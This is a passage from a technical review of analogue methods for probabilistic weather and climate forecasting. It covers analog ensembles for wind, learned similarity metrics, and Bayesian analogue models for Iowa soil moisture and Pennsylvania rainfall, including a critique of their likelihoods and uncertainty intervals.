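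Overall, the analog ensemble matched or beat both calibrated competitors, in skill and in value to users who must weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it prevents. For wind above 10 m/s, it significantly beat logistic regression but not the calibrated ensemble. For heavy rain, by contrast, analogues and regression were about equal. The short archive may partly explain the difference, since a year of data contains few strong winds to fit a curve to.

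The analog ensemble and logistic regression need less real-time computation than the calibrated ensemble because they use one model run instead of 21. But *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models* (2019) stresses that the analog search takes up memory because it must keep every past forecast and observation available, and proposes a generative neural network instead. The test covered only 100 days of spring and summer, so it gives little evidence about winter storms.

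### Errors in the spread

In a good ensemble, the spread predicts the size of the error. On days when the members have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, for example, their mean should miss the observation by about 1 m/s. The analog ensemble's small spreads were too small and its large spreads too large, so it exaggerated the difference between days that were easy to forecast and days that were difficult.

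Some of this would occur even with perfect analogues, because the standard deviation of 21 draws from a normal distribution has a sampling error of about 1/√(2 × 20), or 16%. Days with a small spread therefore include many on which the sample happened to be too narrow, and days with a large spread include many on which it was too wide. With 11 members the error is about 22%, and Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with an ensemble of that size.

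More members would reduce this noise, but the extra ones would be poorer matches. In an archive of about 400 days, 21 analogues are already 5% of the candidates. Delle Monache and colleagues also found that shortening the training period by six months made the forecasts less skilful.

### Correcting forecasts of strong wind

A short archive does the most harm when the forecast is extreme. If a wind speed occurs on 2% of days, a 400-day archive contains about eight such days, so even a perfect search must include at least 13 calmer days among its 21 analogs. The forecast probability of that wind speed then cannot exceed 8/21, or 38%, even when the event is certain. Four years of data would contain about 29 such days, which removes this ceiling, but the best matches would still tend to be calmer days.

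Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Power Forecasts for Rare Events*, found that the analog ensemble's underestimate of rare strong winds depends on the difference between the current forecast, f, and the mean of the selected past forecasts, ⟨f_an⟩. Their simplest correction adds f − ⟨f_an⟩ to each member. If the model predicts 18 m/s and the best 21 matches average only 14 m/s, every member goes up by 4 m/s. The corrected ensemble can therefore include winds stronger than any in the archive, which is impossible with the original method.

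This correction assumes a linear relation between forecasts and observations. Adding the full difference also assumes that the relation has a slope of one, which is too steep for an imperfect model. In the idealised case used for rain, with a correlation of 0.6, an extra 4 m/s in the forecast raises the expected wind by only 2.4 m/s, so the full correction would overshoot by 1.6 m/s. The linear assumption does not hold for wind power, because a turbine's output rises steeply with the wind and then levels off. Alessandrini and colleagues therefore use the turbine's power curve to calculate the adjustment.

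*Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) tested the correction at more than 500 American stations. The correction significantly reduced the underestimate. It also improved the CRPS for winds above 10 m/s, mainly by making the probabilities more reliable.

A related approach collects past forecast errors instead of past observations. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (2026) applies it to the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. It finds past situations similar to the current one by comparing the last 12 hours of observations, the model's predictions for those hours, and its predictions for the days ahead. The errors that followed those situations give the distribution around the current forecast.

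If oᵢ is a past observation and fᵢ its forecast, adding the past error to the current forecast f gives f + (oᵢ − fᵢ). Averaging this over the analogues gives Alessandrini and colleagues' corrected mean, so it makes the same assumption about the slope. *KReF* (2026), a general method for time series, also retrieves past errors but uses them to correct each quantile of the forecast separately, so the upper end of the distribution can move by a different amount from the lower end.

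In Croatia, where the cold bora wind gusts down the coastal mountains, Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec found in *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing* that analogues reduced errors most in complex terrain. Forecasts of rare strong winds improved in some cases, especially after a statistical correction that made such forecasts more frequent. The large errors that remained occurred mainly because the wind dropped briefly during a storm, or because the storm began or ended later than forecast, a timing error that adjusting the wind speed cannot correct.

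### Choosing the weights

Setting every weight to one treats temperature as equally relevant to a wind forecast as the wind itself. *Predictor-weighting strategies for probabilistic wind power forecasting with an analog ensemble* (2015) instead tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one with the lowest CRPS on past data. At five wind farms in Europe and the United States, this improved the forecasts by up to 20% over matching only wind speed and direction at 10 m. The best combination depended strongly on the terrain, the local winds and how the air was layered, so a forecaster can't simply reuse one site's weights at another.

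Trying every combination of weights soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the weights can be made to add up to one and varied in steps of 0.1. Five variables then give 1,001 combinations, each of which requires a new set of forecasts for the past. Ten variables give about 92,000, and the 227 variables that Hu and colleagues took from an American model would give about 10¹⁷. Most users of the analog ensemble have therefore matched only a few variables, chosen by experience.

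### From stations to maps

A station forecast requires past observations from that station. In *Gridded probabilistic weather forecasts with an analog ensemble*, Sperati, Alessandrini and Delle Monache (2017) replaced these observations with an analysis, a gridded estimate of the actual weather that combines measurements with a model. They searched for analogs separately at each grid point and forecast wind up to six days ahead from ECMWF's deterministic model.

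Separate searches select different dates at neighbouring points, so the first member of the ensemble may be stormy at one point and calm at the next. This doesn't affect the probabilities at either point, but it makes the probability that both will be windy unreliable, which matters to power grid operators. Sperati and colleagues corrected this with the Schaake shuffle, which reorders the members according to past weather.

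Suppose three members have winds of 4, 6 and 9 m/s at one point and 3, 5 and 8 m/s at its neighbour. The shuffle reorders the values at each point to match the ranking of the winds on three past dates. If the first date was the calmest at both points, the second the windiest and the third in between, the first member gets 4 and 3 m/s, the second 9 and 8 m/s, and the third 6 and 5 m/s. Each point keeps the same three values, and one member in three has winds above 7 m/s at both.

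The gridded analog ensemble was more skilful than a calibrated version of ECMWF's ensemble for the first two days and competitive with it on the third. From then until the sixth day, the calibrated ensemble was more skilful. The analog ensemble's lower skill at longer range fits what Hamill and Whitaker found for rain when they matched single members instead of the ensemble average. The analog ensemble needed about one sixth of the computing power.

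Analogues can still help at longer range where the raw forecast is poor. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Weeks 1-2 Forecasts of 2-m Temperature in the Sierra Nevada*, applied the analog ensemble to NOAA's reforecasts to predict daily temperatures on a 4-km grid, which California needs to forecast snowmelt. From April to July, the method reduced the root-mean-square error by 1 °C overall, with reductions of 60% one day ahead and 20% fifteen days ahead. Between 3,000 and 3,500 m, the error fell by 4 °C and the correlation with observed temperatures rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

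These gains are measured against the dynamical forecasts, which are easier to beat than the calibrated ensemble that Sperati and colleagues used for comparison. A coarse model smooths out mountains, and air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a model surface 600 m too low would by itself make the forecast about 4 °C too warm. Much simpler corrections could remove a constant error like this.

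### Letting a network decide what counts as similar

Hu and colleagues avoided the search for weights by training a neural network to measure similarity. The network compresses the 227 forecast variables into 20 numbers, called latent features, and the analogues are the past forecasts whose latent features are closest to those of the current forecast. As before, the observations corresponding to those past forecasts are the ensemble members.

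To train the network, one needs examples of forecasts that ought to count as similar. Hu and colleagues obtained them by reversing the usual search. They took a past date, found other dates on which the station had observed nearly the same value, and treated the forecasts for those dates as similar, however different they looked. Training uses triplets consisting of a target forecast F, a similar one F₊ and a dissimilar one F₋. It adjusts the network E to reduce

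L = Σ ( ‖E(F) − E(F₊)‖ − ‖E(F) − E(F₋)‖ + α ),

where the sum runs over the triplets and the margin α says how much closer the similar forecast should be.

One objection is that equal observations can come from different weather. Moderate sunshine at noon may mean thin cloud in June or a clear sky in winter. Hu and colleagues reply that they search separately for each place and lead time, which controls for location and time of day, and that they choose the examples partly at random. Neither step controls for the season, which the network has to infer from the forecast variables.

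Hu, Cervone and colleagues tested the method on wind and solar radiation in Pennsylvania, using a US model on a 12-km grid, an archive from 2011 to 2018 and 11 analogues. Their earlier preprint, *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021), gives the average root-mean-square errors over 1,225 grid points on afternoons in 2019. The wind errors cover only winds above 4 m/s.

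| Method | Solar radiation (W/m²) | Surface wind (m/s) | Wind at 80 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model forecast, uncorrected | 158.0 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Analogues, 227 variables, equal weights | 162.4 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Analogues, 5 variables, optimised weights | 133.7 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Learned similarity, trained at 1 point | 136.6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Learned similarity, trained at 100 points | 130.3 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

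Matching on all 227 variables with equal weight was worse than leaving the model uncorrected, because most of the variables have little to do with the predictand and their differences outweigh those in the relevant ones. Learning the similarity measure reduced the error by 2.5% for solar radiation, 9% for surface wind and 7% for wind at 80 m compared with matching on five well-weighted variables, but only when the training data came from many places. Training separate networks for calmer and windier areas gave no further improvement.

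The wind ensembles also had an almost flat rank histogram at the one station Hu and colleagues checked, near Pennsylvania State University, and an average bias of 0.08 m/s, against −0.26 m/s for the five variables. They report statistical significance only against the equal-weight version, the weaker competitor.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the learned similarity helps most in difficult cases, because its advantage was greatest where the uncorrected model made large errors. But sorting forecasts by the size of the model's error favours any correction, since almost any change improves a badly wrong forecast and worsens a nearly perfect one. Both analogue methods did worse than the uncorrected model in the group with the smallest errors. The learned similarity's lead over the weighted analogues in the other groups is better evidence, because the same sorting applies to both.

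The most useful result may be that the learned similarity copes better with changes to the forecast model. The US model had minor updates every few months, so old forecasts gradually stopped making the same errors as new ones. With five weighted variables, the analog ensemble's errors stopped falling once the archive reached about four years and rose slightly with eight years, but with the learned similarity they kept falling. The network uses observations to learn which forecasts belong together, so it can match an old forecast to a new one even if the model has since changed. Hu and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the differences were small.

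The Hong Kong system in *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (2025), in real-time use since May 2022, forecasts the category of daily rain from the top 25 analogues. It compares the latest forecasts with the past using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Forecasters can look up each of the 25 dates, whereas an ordinary neural forecast is harder to trace to past cases. Hu and colleagues object to autoencoders in general because the features that best reproduce the forecast may not be the ones that predict the outcome. The Hong Kong system partly addresses this problem by optimising the weights of the features.

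*Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) uses analogues as the starting point for adding kilometre-scale detail to a global forecast from ECMWF's model. The method compares the current global state with 1,000 archived dates, keeps the nearest 64 and draws 20 of them at random. From each it takes a compressed version of the regional detail that the global state left out on that date, and a neural network transforms this into a detailed field for the current forecast. The transformation is deterministic, so the ensemble spread comes entirely from the choice of analogues. Each member starts from the weather of a whole region on one date, so neighbouring places should remain consistent without a shuffle. The 64th-best match among 1,000 dates would be a poor analogue on its own, and the method relies on the network to correct for the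 mismatch.

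## A Bayesian analogue model for soil moisture in Iowa

In the analog ensemble, the forecaster picks the number of analogues and their weights, and the forecast distribution does not account for uncertainty in those choices. McDermott and Wikle (*Environmetrics*, 2016) instead put priors on both. They knew of no earlier analogue method using embeddings that derived its uncertainty from a statistical model.

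The model forecasts soil moisture across Iowa in mid-May, an important time for planting corn there, from Pacific temperatures one, three or six months earlier. A farmer who learns in November that the soil will probably be dry in May can still change the planting date, fertiliser and irrigation. Although nobody can forecast a particular day's weather that far ahead, the ocean changes slowly, and El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, shift rainfall over North America for months at a time. Rainfall does not respond linearly to ocean temperature, nor soil moisture to rainfall, so a linear model may miss part of the relationship, while analogue methods do not require a formula for it.

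The sea temperatures are monthly values from 1915 to 2008 at 3,132 points on a 2° grid. The soil moisture data cover the same years at 4,053 points in Iowa. They come from a land-surface model, but their variability agrees with that of observed soil moisture. McDermott and Wikle average the soil moisture over the 11 days centred on 15 May and express both quantities as anomalies, or departures from the 1970–1999 average for the month. They fit a separate model to each of Iowa's nine crop reporting districts.

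### From ocean maps to a weighted average

The model uses EOFs to reduce sea temperature and soil moisture to short lists of coefficients. Twelve patterns account for about 72% of the variation in sea temperature, so 12 coefficients, β_t, represent the sea temperature in month t, one for the strength of each pattern. Five patterns describe the soil moisture in each district, with coefficients α_t.

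McDermott and Wikle put the coefficients of q successive months side by side in an embedding matrix,

B_t = [β_t, β_{t−1}, …, β_{t−q+1}],

with 12 rows and q columns. For a forecast six months ahead, the columns are November, October, September and so on.

They compare these matrices with the Procrustes distance, a measure from the statistics of shapes. After centring both matrices, one rotates and rescales the past matrix until it fits the present one as closely as possible, and the distance is the mismatch that remains:

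d = ‖B_now − s R B_past‖.

Here R is the best rotation, s is the best scaling factor, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both R and s are computed directly from the two matrices, so they add no unknowns to the model. A final division puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the coefficient of the El Niño pattern was 1, 2 and 3 over the last three months, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in some past year, with all other coefficients at zero. The Euclidean distance between the two sequences is √(0.25 + 1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.9. The Procrustes distance is zero, because doubling the past sequence reproduces the present one. Years with a small Procrustes distance are therefore those in which the ocean followed a similar path, even if more weakly.

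The Procrustes distance can also match the present path to its opposite, a growing La Niña. The sequence −1, −2, −3 is the present path rotated by 180 degrees, so its distance is also zero. The soil moisture that followed that La Niña would enter the forecast with its sign unchanged. McDermott and Wikle found that the Procrustes distance gave more skilful forecasts than the Euclidean distance, so it seems to have helped on balance, but they give no figures for the comparison.

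Only the m nearest past sequences count. Each gets a weight from a Gaussian kernel,

w = exp(−d² / 2θ),

where θ is the bandwidth, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one. The forecast for the soil coefficients is the weighted average of what followed the m sequences, plus an error:

α_{t+τ} = Σ w_ℓ α_{ℓ+τ} + ε,  ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

where τ is the lead time and ℓ runs over the past dates. The error is normal, with the same variance σ² for all five coefficients. Multiplying the coefficients by the EOF patterns turns them back into a map of the district.

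The model gives each past date one weight for all five coefficients, so each date contributes a whole map to the average. This keeps the forecasts for neighbouring fields in a district consistent without the shuffle that Sperati and colleagues needed for wind. But the model chooses analogues independently for each of the nine districts, so it cannot give the probability that, for example, two adjacent districts will both be dry.

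McDermott and Wikle's library is small, with at most 174 entries covering mid-April and mid-May soil moisture for every year from 1915 to 2001. By Van den Dool's formula, a library of 174 independent states is 95% certain to contain a match in two degrees of freedom only if the criterion is loose enough that about one random pair in eight agrees in each of them. McDermott and Wikle include April because soil moisture has similar spatial patterns in the two months, but the April entries may add less than their number suggests. In their test, using a year's April anomalies as the forecast for that May did worse than climatology in all nine districts.

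### Four unknowns and their priors

That leaves four unknowns in each district:

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Number of neighbours m | Every whole number from 1 to 15 equally likely |
| Embedding length q, in months | Every whole number from 2 to 24 equally likely |
| Bandwidth θ | Inverse-gamma(2, 1) |
| Error variance σ² | Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) |

The inverse-gamma is a skewed distribution over positive numbers that statisticians often use for variances. The prior on σ² is so vague that the data determine σ² almost entirely. The prior on the bandwidth is more informative. Because no distance exceeds 1, any bandwidth much above 1 weights the neighbours almost equally, and McDermott and Wikle chose their prior to favour smaller values. The preference is mild, since the prior still gives a 26% chance to bandwidths above 1. It gives only about a 0.05% chance to bandwidths below 0.1,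 so very uneven weights need strong support from the data.

McDermott and Wikle let m and q vary separately, whereas simplex projection sets one based on the other. Varying q alone can change the forecast greatly.

They fit the model to the 37 Mays from 1965 to 2001. The posterior is proportional to the product of the four priors and 37 normal densities:

p(θ, m, q, σ² | data) ∝ p(θ) p(m) p(q) p(σ²) × ∏_t N(α_t ; Σ w_ℓ α_ℓ , σ²I).

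Each density measures how well the weighted average of the other dates predicts soil moisture in May of year t. The library must exclude that May. Otherwise its distance to itself would be zero, and the best fit would come from a tiny bandwidth that copied each May from itself.

McDermott and Wikle sample from this posterior with MCMC. Each iteration draws σ² from its distribution given the current values of the other three unknowns, and proposes new values for those three. In the standard version, a proposal that raises the posterior density always replaces the old value, and one that lowers it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. They ran 5,000 iterations for each model and discarded the first 500, which still depended on the starting values.

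To forecast May 2003 from November 2002, the forecaster uses the parameter values from each of the remaining 4,500 draws in turn to build the embedding matrix with q, find the m nearest neighbours, weight them with θ, average the soil moisture that followed, and add a random normal error with variance σ². The 4,500 results are a sample from the posterior predictive distribution. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each location give a 95% interval.

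### What the bandwidth does to one forecast

Suppose the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and that the soil moisture anomalies that followed them were −10, 0 and 20 mm. (All the figures here are invented.) With a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel values are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45 and exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.17. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, and the forecast is

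0.57 × (−10) + 0.31 × 0 + 0.12 × 20 ≈ −3.4 mm.

With a bandwidth of 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31, and the forecast is about +2.5 mm. The same three past years thus predict a dry May or a wet one, depending only on the bandwidth. The number of neighbours matters just as much:

| Neighbours kept | Forecast with θ = 0.1 (mm) | Forecast with θ = 1 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
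| 3 | −3.4 | +2.5 |

Now let σ be 5 mm and let the two bandwidths be equally probable after the data, with three neighbours in both cases. A forecaster who settled on θ = 0.1 would give a 25% chance of a wetter May than normal, and one who settled on θ = 1 would give 69%. Averaging over the two gives 47%, which describes the situation much better. The standard deviation of the forecast also rises from 5 mm to about 5.8 mm, because the variance now has two parts:

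forecast variance = σ² + variance of the weighted average across the draws = 25 + 8.8.

This formula does not include the spread of the neighbours' outcomes. In the analog ensemble, outcomes of −10, 0 and 20 mm would directly produce a wide distribution. In the Iowa model they affect the width only indirectly, by making the weighted average sensitive to θ and m. If the outcomes had been −3, −4 and −4 mm, the forecast with θ = 0.1 would still have been −3.4 mm, and its uncertainty for fixed parameters would still have been 5 mm. The two cases differ only after averaging over the parameters, which adds almost nothing to the 5 mm in the second case because the forecast hardly changes with θ.

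For a given district, σ² has the same posterior every year. McDermott and Wikle note that their intervals are narrower in some years than in others. By this formula, all of that variation comes from the second part, which measures how much the forecasts differ between parameter settings.

### The test on seven Mays

McDermott and Wikle held out 2002 to 2008 to test four variants of their model. The main variant uses separate EOFs for the ocean and the soil. Another uses patterns computed jointly from both fields, and a third uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds ocean and soil patterns that vary together. The fourth keeps the EOFs of the main variant but measures similarity by a mixture of sea temperature and soil moisture.

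They compare these with eight other methods. One is a multiple linear regression of soil moisture on sea temperature, and another is Van den Dool's constructed analogue, which also amounts to a linear regression. Two others predict each location's soil moisture from its values in the previous one or two Mays. The rest are climatology, the previous May's value, the same year's April value, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

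At six months, one of the four Bayesian variants had the lowest mean squared error in each of the nine districts. At three months, the constructed analogue had the lowest error in six districts and a Bayesian variant did in three. At one month, the random forest was best in five districts, repeating the previous May's value was best in two, and a Bayesian variant was best in two. Across all 27 cases, a Bayesian variant ranked first in 14 and first or second in 20.

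These counts overstate the method's skill, because the best variant differed from district to district. At six months, the main variant was best in three districts, the joint patterns in one, the canonical correlations in two and the mixed distance in three. A forecaster in 2001 would not have known which variant to use in each district. McDermott and Wikle suggest that a longer test could show which patterns suit which district, but seven years are too few for that. Averaged over the districts, the main variant's squared error at six months was 7% below climatology's. Choosing the best variant in each district with hindsight would raise the reduction to 15%.

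The appendix tables of McDermott and Wikle allow a stricter test, with the main variant alone against climatology. It had the lower squared error in seven of nine districts at six months, three of nine at three months and five of nine at one month. In all, it won 15 of 27 comparisons. Averaging the tables over the nine districts gives these mean squared errors:

| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
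|---|---|---|---|
| Main Bayesian analogue variant | 5.05 | 5.49 | 4.58 |
| Climatology | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Constructed analogue | 6.05 | 4.03 | 6.22 |
| Linear regression | 6.15 | 4.16 | 5.95 |
| Random forest | 4.46 | 6.05 | 5.38 |

McDermott and Wikle suspect that the soil responds more nonlinearly to the ocean at the leads where the analogues and the random forest do well. That is plausible for six months, but it does not easily explain the whole table. The linear methods beat climatology by 16% to 19% at three months but did more than 20% worse than climatology at one month, when they had more recent ocean data. A real relation is unlikely to be linear in February but strongly nonlinear in both April and November. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The average of seven squared normal errors has a relative standard error of √(2/7), or about 53%. Comparing two methods on the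 same seven Mays removes some of this noise, but neighboring districts share most of their weather, so the nine districts amount to far fewer than nine independent tests.

The anomaly correlation, which measures whether the forecast and observed maps depart from normal in the same direction, regardless of how strongly, helps to explain the six-month gain. At six months, the main variant and linear regression both averaged 0.23 over the nine districts, but the regression's squared error was 30% higher. The regression got the direction right about as often but forecast anomalies that were too large. An average over several past Mays tends to stay close to normal, which is the safer forecast when the relation is weak. Much of the advantage over regression in this test may therefore have come from forecasting smaller anomalies rather than from any nonlinear pattern that the analogues captured.

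At three months, the main variant's anomaly correlation was negative in six of the nine districts. Negative correlations would arise if the Procrustes distance matched warm events with cold ones, but with so few years they could also be due to chance.

In a later paper, the same two statisticians wrote that the Iowa model could forecast skilfully up to six months ahead. The table modestly supports that claim at six months, but not at shorter leads.

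### Intervals without a score

McDermott and Wikle present rigorous uncertainty estimates as the main benefit of the Bayesian approach, but in their preprint they score only the mean forecast, by squared error and anomaly correlation. They graph the 95% intervals for one district's map in May 2003 and for each district's average over the seven years, and acknowledge that some are wide and highly skewed. They do not report how often the observed values fell inside the intervals, or the CRPS.

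Counting how many of seven yearly observations fell inside the intervals would have given little evidence about their coverage. Intervals that covered only 80% of outcomes would still contain all seven observations about one time in five. CRPS would have been more informative, and it could also have been used to compare the model with the climatological distribution.

The later paper *Deep Echo State Networks with Uncertainty Quantification for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (McDermott and Wikle, 2018) shows that the choice of score matters. It forecasts May soil moisture over the whole US corn belt from the previous November's sea temperatures, using echo state networks, which are neural networks with random internal weights, so that only the output weights need fitting. The Bayesian and non-Bayesian versions of the two-layer network had almost the same squared error over 2012 to 2017, but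 the Bayesian version's CRPS was 17% lower. A plain linear model had a squared error 6% higher than the non-Bayesian network's but a CRPS 14% lower. The non-Bayesian network was the worst calibrated of these models, with spreads that were unrealistically small for a forecast six months ahead, but ranking by squared error alone would have put it near the top.

The Iowa model's intervals are probably too narrow, partly because it uses a single error variance for all five soil patterns. The leading pattern, usually the whole district being wetter or drier than normal, varies far more than the fifth. If the true error variances of the five coefficients were 50, 10, 5, 3 and 2, the model would estimate a common variance near their average, 14, and its 95% interval for the leading coefficient would cover the outcome only about 70% of the time. The interval for the fifth would be much too wide,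 but a farmer cares mainly about the first. McDermott and Wikle chose the single variance for simplicity.

The model also treats variation outside the five patterns as noise and leaves it out of the forecast, but this matters less. If the five patterns captured 90% of the variance at a location and the forecast had little skill, the interval would be about 5% too narrow. McDermott and Wikle list this omission as something to improve, and their 2018 network adds back the variance of the discarded patterns.

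A bigger gap is that each variant's intervals ignore uncertainty about the type of pattern. McDermott and Wikle averaged over m, q and θ but fixed the type of pattern by hand. That choice nearly doubled the squared error at six months in the third district, from 5.3 with separate EOFs to 9.9 with canonical correlations, compared with 6.0 for climatology. Earlier methods that fixed the bandwidth had the same problem.

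### A likelihood that counts some years twice

The posterior itself has a more technical weakness. The likelihood of a series of years is their joint probability density, which can be written as the density of the first year times the density of each later year given only the years before it.

McDermott and Wikle's model equation sums only over past dates, but their fitting step also uses later ones. It predicts May 1970 from every other year up to 2001, including 1980, and it uses 1970 to predict May 1980. Because the years are used to predict each other, multiplying these densities does not give the joint density of the data. Statisticians call such a product a pseudo-likelihood.

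A two-year example shows the consequence. Suppose that each year is the other's only neighbour, so that the model predicts each outcome by the other with error variance σ². The data inform σ² only through the difference δ between the two outcomes. The proper likelihood includes the factor exp(−δ²/2σ²)/σ once, but the product of the two conditional densities includes it twice. This repetition leaves the estimate of σ² unchanged but makes its posterior as narrow as if the forecaster had observed two independent differences.

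The Iowa model departs further from a proper likelihood because neighbour relations are often one-sided. If 1970's nearest neighbour is 1980, but 1980's is 1995, the density for 1970 depends on 1980 while the density for 1980 does not depend on 1970. In a joint distribution, dependence between two quantities, given all the others, is always mutual. In *A Bayesian reassessment of nearest-neighbour classification*, Cucala, Marin and colleagues (2008) point out that for almost any data set, no joint distribution has such conditional densities. The Procrustes distance is also one-sided because it always transforms the past sequence to fit the present one.

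Cucala and colleagues also tested a pseudo-likelihood in a related problem, where points are assigned to one of two classes by the classes of their neighbours. They made the neighbour relation symmetric so that a true joint distribution existed, and compared its exact posterior with the one from the pseudo-likelihood. With 250 training points, the pseudo-likelihood clearly overestimated both the number of neighbours and the strength of their influence. The share of misclassified test points hardly changed, at 8.7% against 8.4% or 8.5%, but predicted probabilities in the middle of the range differed considerably. They concluded that the pseudo-likelihood was "not to be trusted for training sets of moderate size". A score for single-valued forecasts, like the squared error used in Iowa, would not have revealed the problem.

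Studies of similar likelihoods mostly find posteriors that are too narrow. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, studied a likelihood that multiplies the densities of all pairs of observations and so uses each observation many times. In their example with 20 locations, their formula implies a posterior standard deviation for the mean that is at most about a third of the correct value. *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) reports the same problem for products of conditional densities, which are closer to the Iowa case.

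The nearest parallel to this model is in kernel regression. *Bayesian bandwidth estimation for local linear fitting in nonparametric regression models* (Shang and Zhang, 2020) also puts inverse-gamma priors on bandwidths and predicts each observation from all the others. In simulations with several predictors, the resulting bandwidths gave more accurate fits than cross-validation or rules of thumb. But Shang and Zhang warn that the posterior variance may be inaccurate and the credible intervals invalid. They see no satisfactory solution, because leaving each observation out of its own prediction undermines the inference, while including it drives the bandwidth to an extreme.

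*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) also shows that when such a likelihood derives from a correct joint model, its posterior settles on the true parameter values as data accumulate, but its intervals usually have the wrong coverage unless the forecaster adjusts them. The Iowa likelihood does not derive from a joint model, so this result does not guarantee that its posterior will settle on the true values.

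The double counting probably has a moderate effect on the forecast intervals in Iowa. Most of the forecast variance is σ², because the forecasts explain little of the variation. The model estimates σ² from its errors in predicting Mays left out of the library, which is a sensible way to estimate the error of a real forecast. With 37 Mays and five coefficients there are 185 such errors, so the posterior estimates σ to within about 5%. Even if the double counting had halved the true amount of information, the uncertainty would be only about 7%.

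The double counting is also limited because most dates in the library, namely every April and every May before 1965, have no factor of their own in the likelihood. If neighbours were spread evenly over the library, only about one in five would be a May with its own factor.

The pseudo-likelihood is more likely to distort the posteriors of m, q and θ. If they are too narrow, the second part of the forecast variance, the variation between parameter settings, is too small. Removing this part entirely would shorten the interval in the worked example by 14%. It is also the only part that differs between years, so a pseudo-likelihood distorts the information about which Mays are harder to forecast.

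Cooley and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one raises the likelihood to a power below one, which widens the posterior. In the two-year example, a power of one half would restore the proper likelihood exactly. But their method estimates the power from many independent repetitions of the data, and Iowa has only one historical record.

McDermott and Wikle could have fixed this more directly by predicting each May only from earlier years, as their equation prescribes. They fitted the model from 1965 onwards with a library that began in 1915, so the product would then have been a proper likelihood given the years before 1965. The library would have been smaller for the early years of the fit, with about 100 entries for May 1965 instead of 173. The fit would also have matched the way a forecaster uses the model, since a forecaster in November 2002 had no data from later Mays.

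## A Bayesian analogue model for daily rainfall in Pennsylvania

In the Iowa model, soil moisture is a weighted average of past values plus a single error term, so measurement error cannot be separated from the error caused by a poor analogue. This does little harm when the data are smooth, but animal counts and daily rainfall are noisier and contain many zeros. Two later hierarchical models handle such data by using the analogues to predict a hidden quantity, around which the observations vary.

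McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh (2017) applied the idea to mallards in *A hierarchical spatiotemporal analog forecasting model for count data*. Aircrews count the ducks over the northern United States and Canada every May, and the model uses 1,067 survey locations from 1970 to 2014. The count at each location follows a Poisson distribution around a hidden expected number. The map of expected numbers is the sum of 14 nonnegative spatial patterns, each with a strength that varies by year. A pattern's strength in a given year follows a normal distribution, cut off at zero, around a weighted average of its strengths in other years. Years get more weight if the Pacific temperatures before them followed a path similar to the one before the given year, measured by the same Procrustes distance as in Iowa. Later forecasts draw on the hidden expected numbers, so if a crew counts three ducks where five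 were expected, the shortfall may be chance and the hidden value can stay near five.

In forecasts a year ahead, the version with EOFs had a lower mean squared error than a Poisson model whose hidden state evolves linearly, by 14% for 2009 and 15% for 2014. McDermott and colleagues judged the 95% intervals only from maps, which show most of the observed counts inside the intervals. Their forecast step, as written, would make the intervals too narrow because it leaves out the random error around the weighted average.

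### From weather maps to rain over a river basin

Bopp and colleagues wanted to estimate flood risk in the Susquehanna river basin, in Pennsylvania and southern New York. A basin floods when heavy rain falls over much of it at once, or for several days in a row. A model could describe the rain at every gauge correctly and still underestimate the risk if it scattered the heavy rain too randomly across the basin.

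Global climate models simulate large patterns of pressure and temperature fairly well, but their grids are too coarse to simulate heavy rain accurately. Bopp and colleagues use analogues to translate a day's large-scale weather into a distribution of rain on the same day. Because the state they match includes the day itself, the method needs that day's weather as input. This comes from a reanalysis for past days, which reconstructs the weather by combining observations with a numerical model, and from a climate simulation for future days. The method is closer to a stochastic weather generator, which produces artificial rain with realistic statistics, than to a weather forecast.

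Most gauges record no rain on most days, so the data have a spike at zero that a normal distribution lacks. Bopp and colleagues therefore model whether it rains separately from how much it rains.

### Where it rains

The wet-or-dry model imagines a smooth random surface Z over the map on each day t. It rains at location s if the surface is above zero there and stays dry if it is not. The surface is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of locations are jointly normal, with a correlation that falls with distance. Its mean is

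μ_t(s) = γ_t + ψ(s)′β_t,

where γ_t is a single number that raises or lowers the whole surface, and ψ(s)′β_t is a sum of smooth bumps that makes some areas wetter than others on that day. The number γ_t, the day's hidden rain level, is the only part that the analogues predict.

The model fixes the variance of Z at 1 because the gauges show only the sign of Z, and doubling Z everywhere would leave every sign unchanged. The chance of rain at s is Φ(μ_t(s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of 0.5 gives a 69% chance of rain, and a mean of −1 gives 16%.

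The correlation makes neighbouring gauges more likely to be wet or dry on the same days. Two gauges that each have a 50% chance of rain would both be wet on 25% of days if they were independent, but on about 40% of days if the surface had a correlation of 0.8 between them.

### How much it rains, and whether extremes strike together

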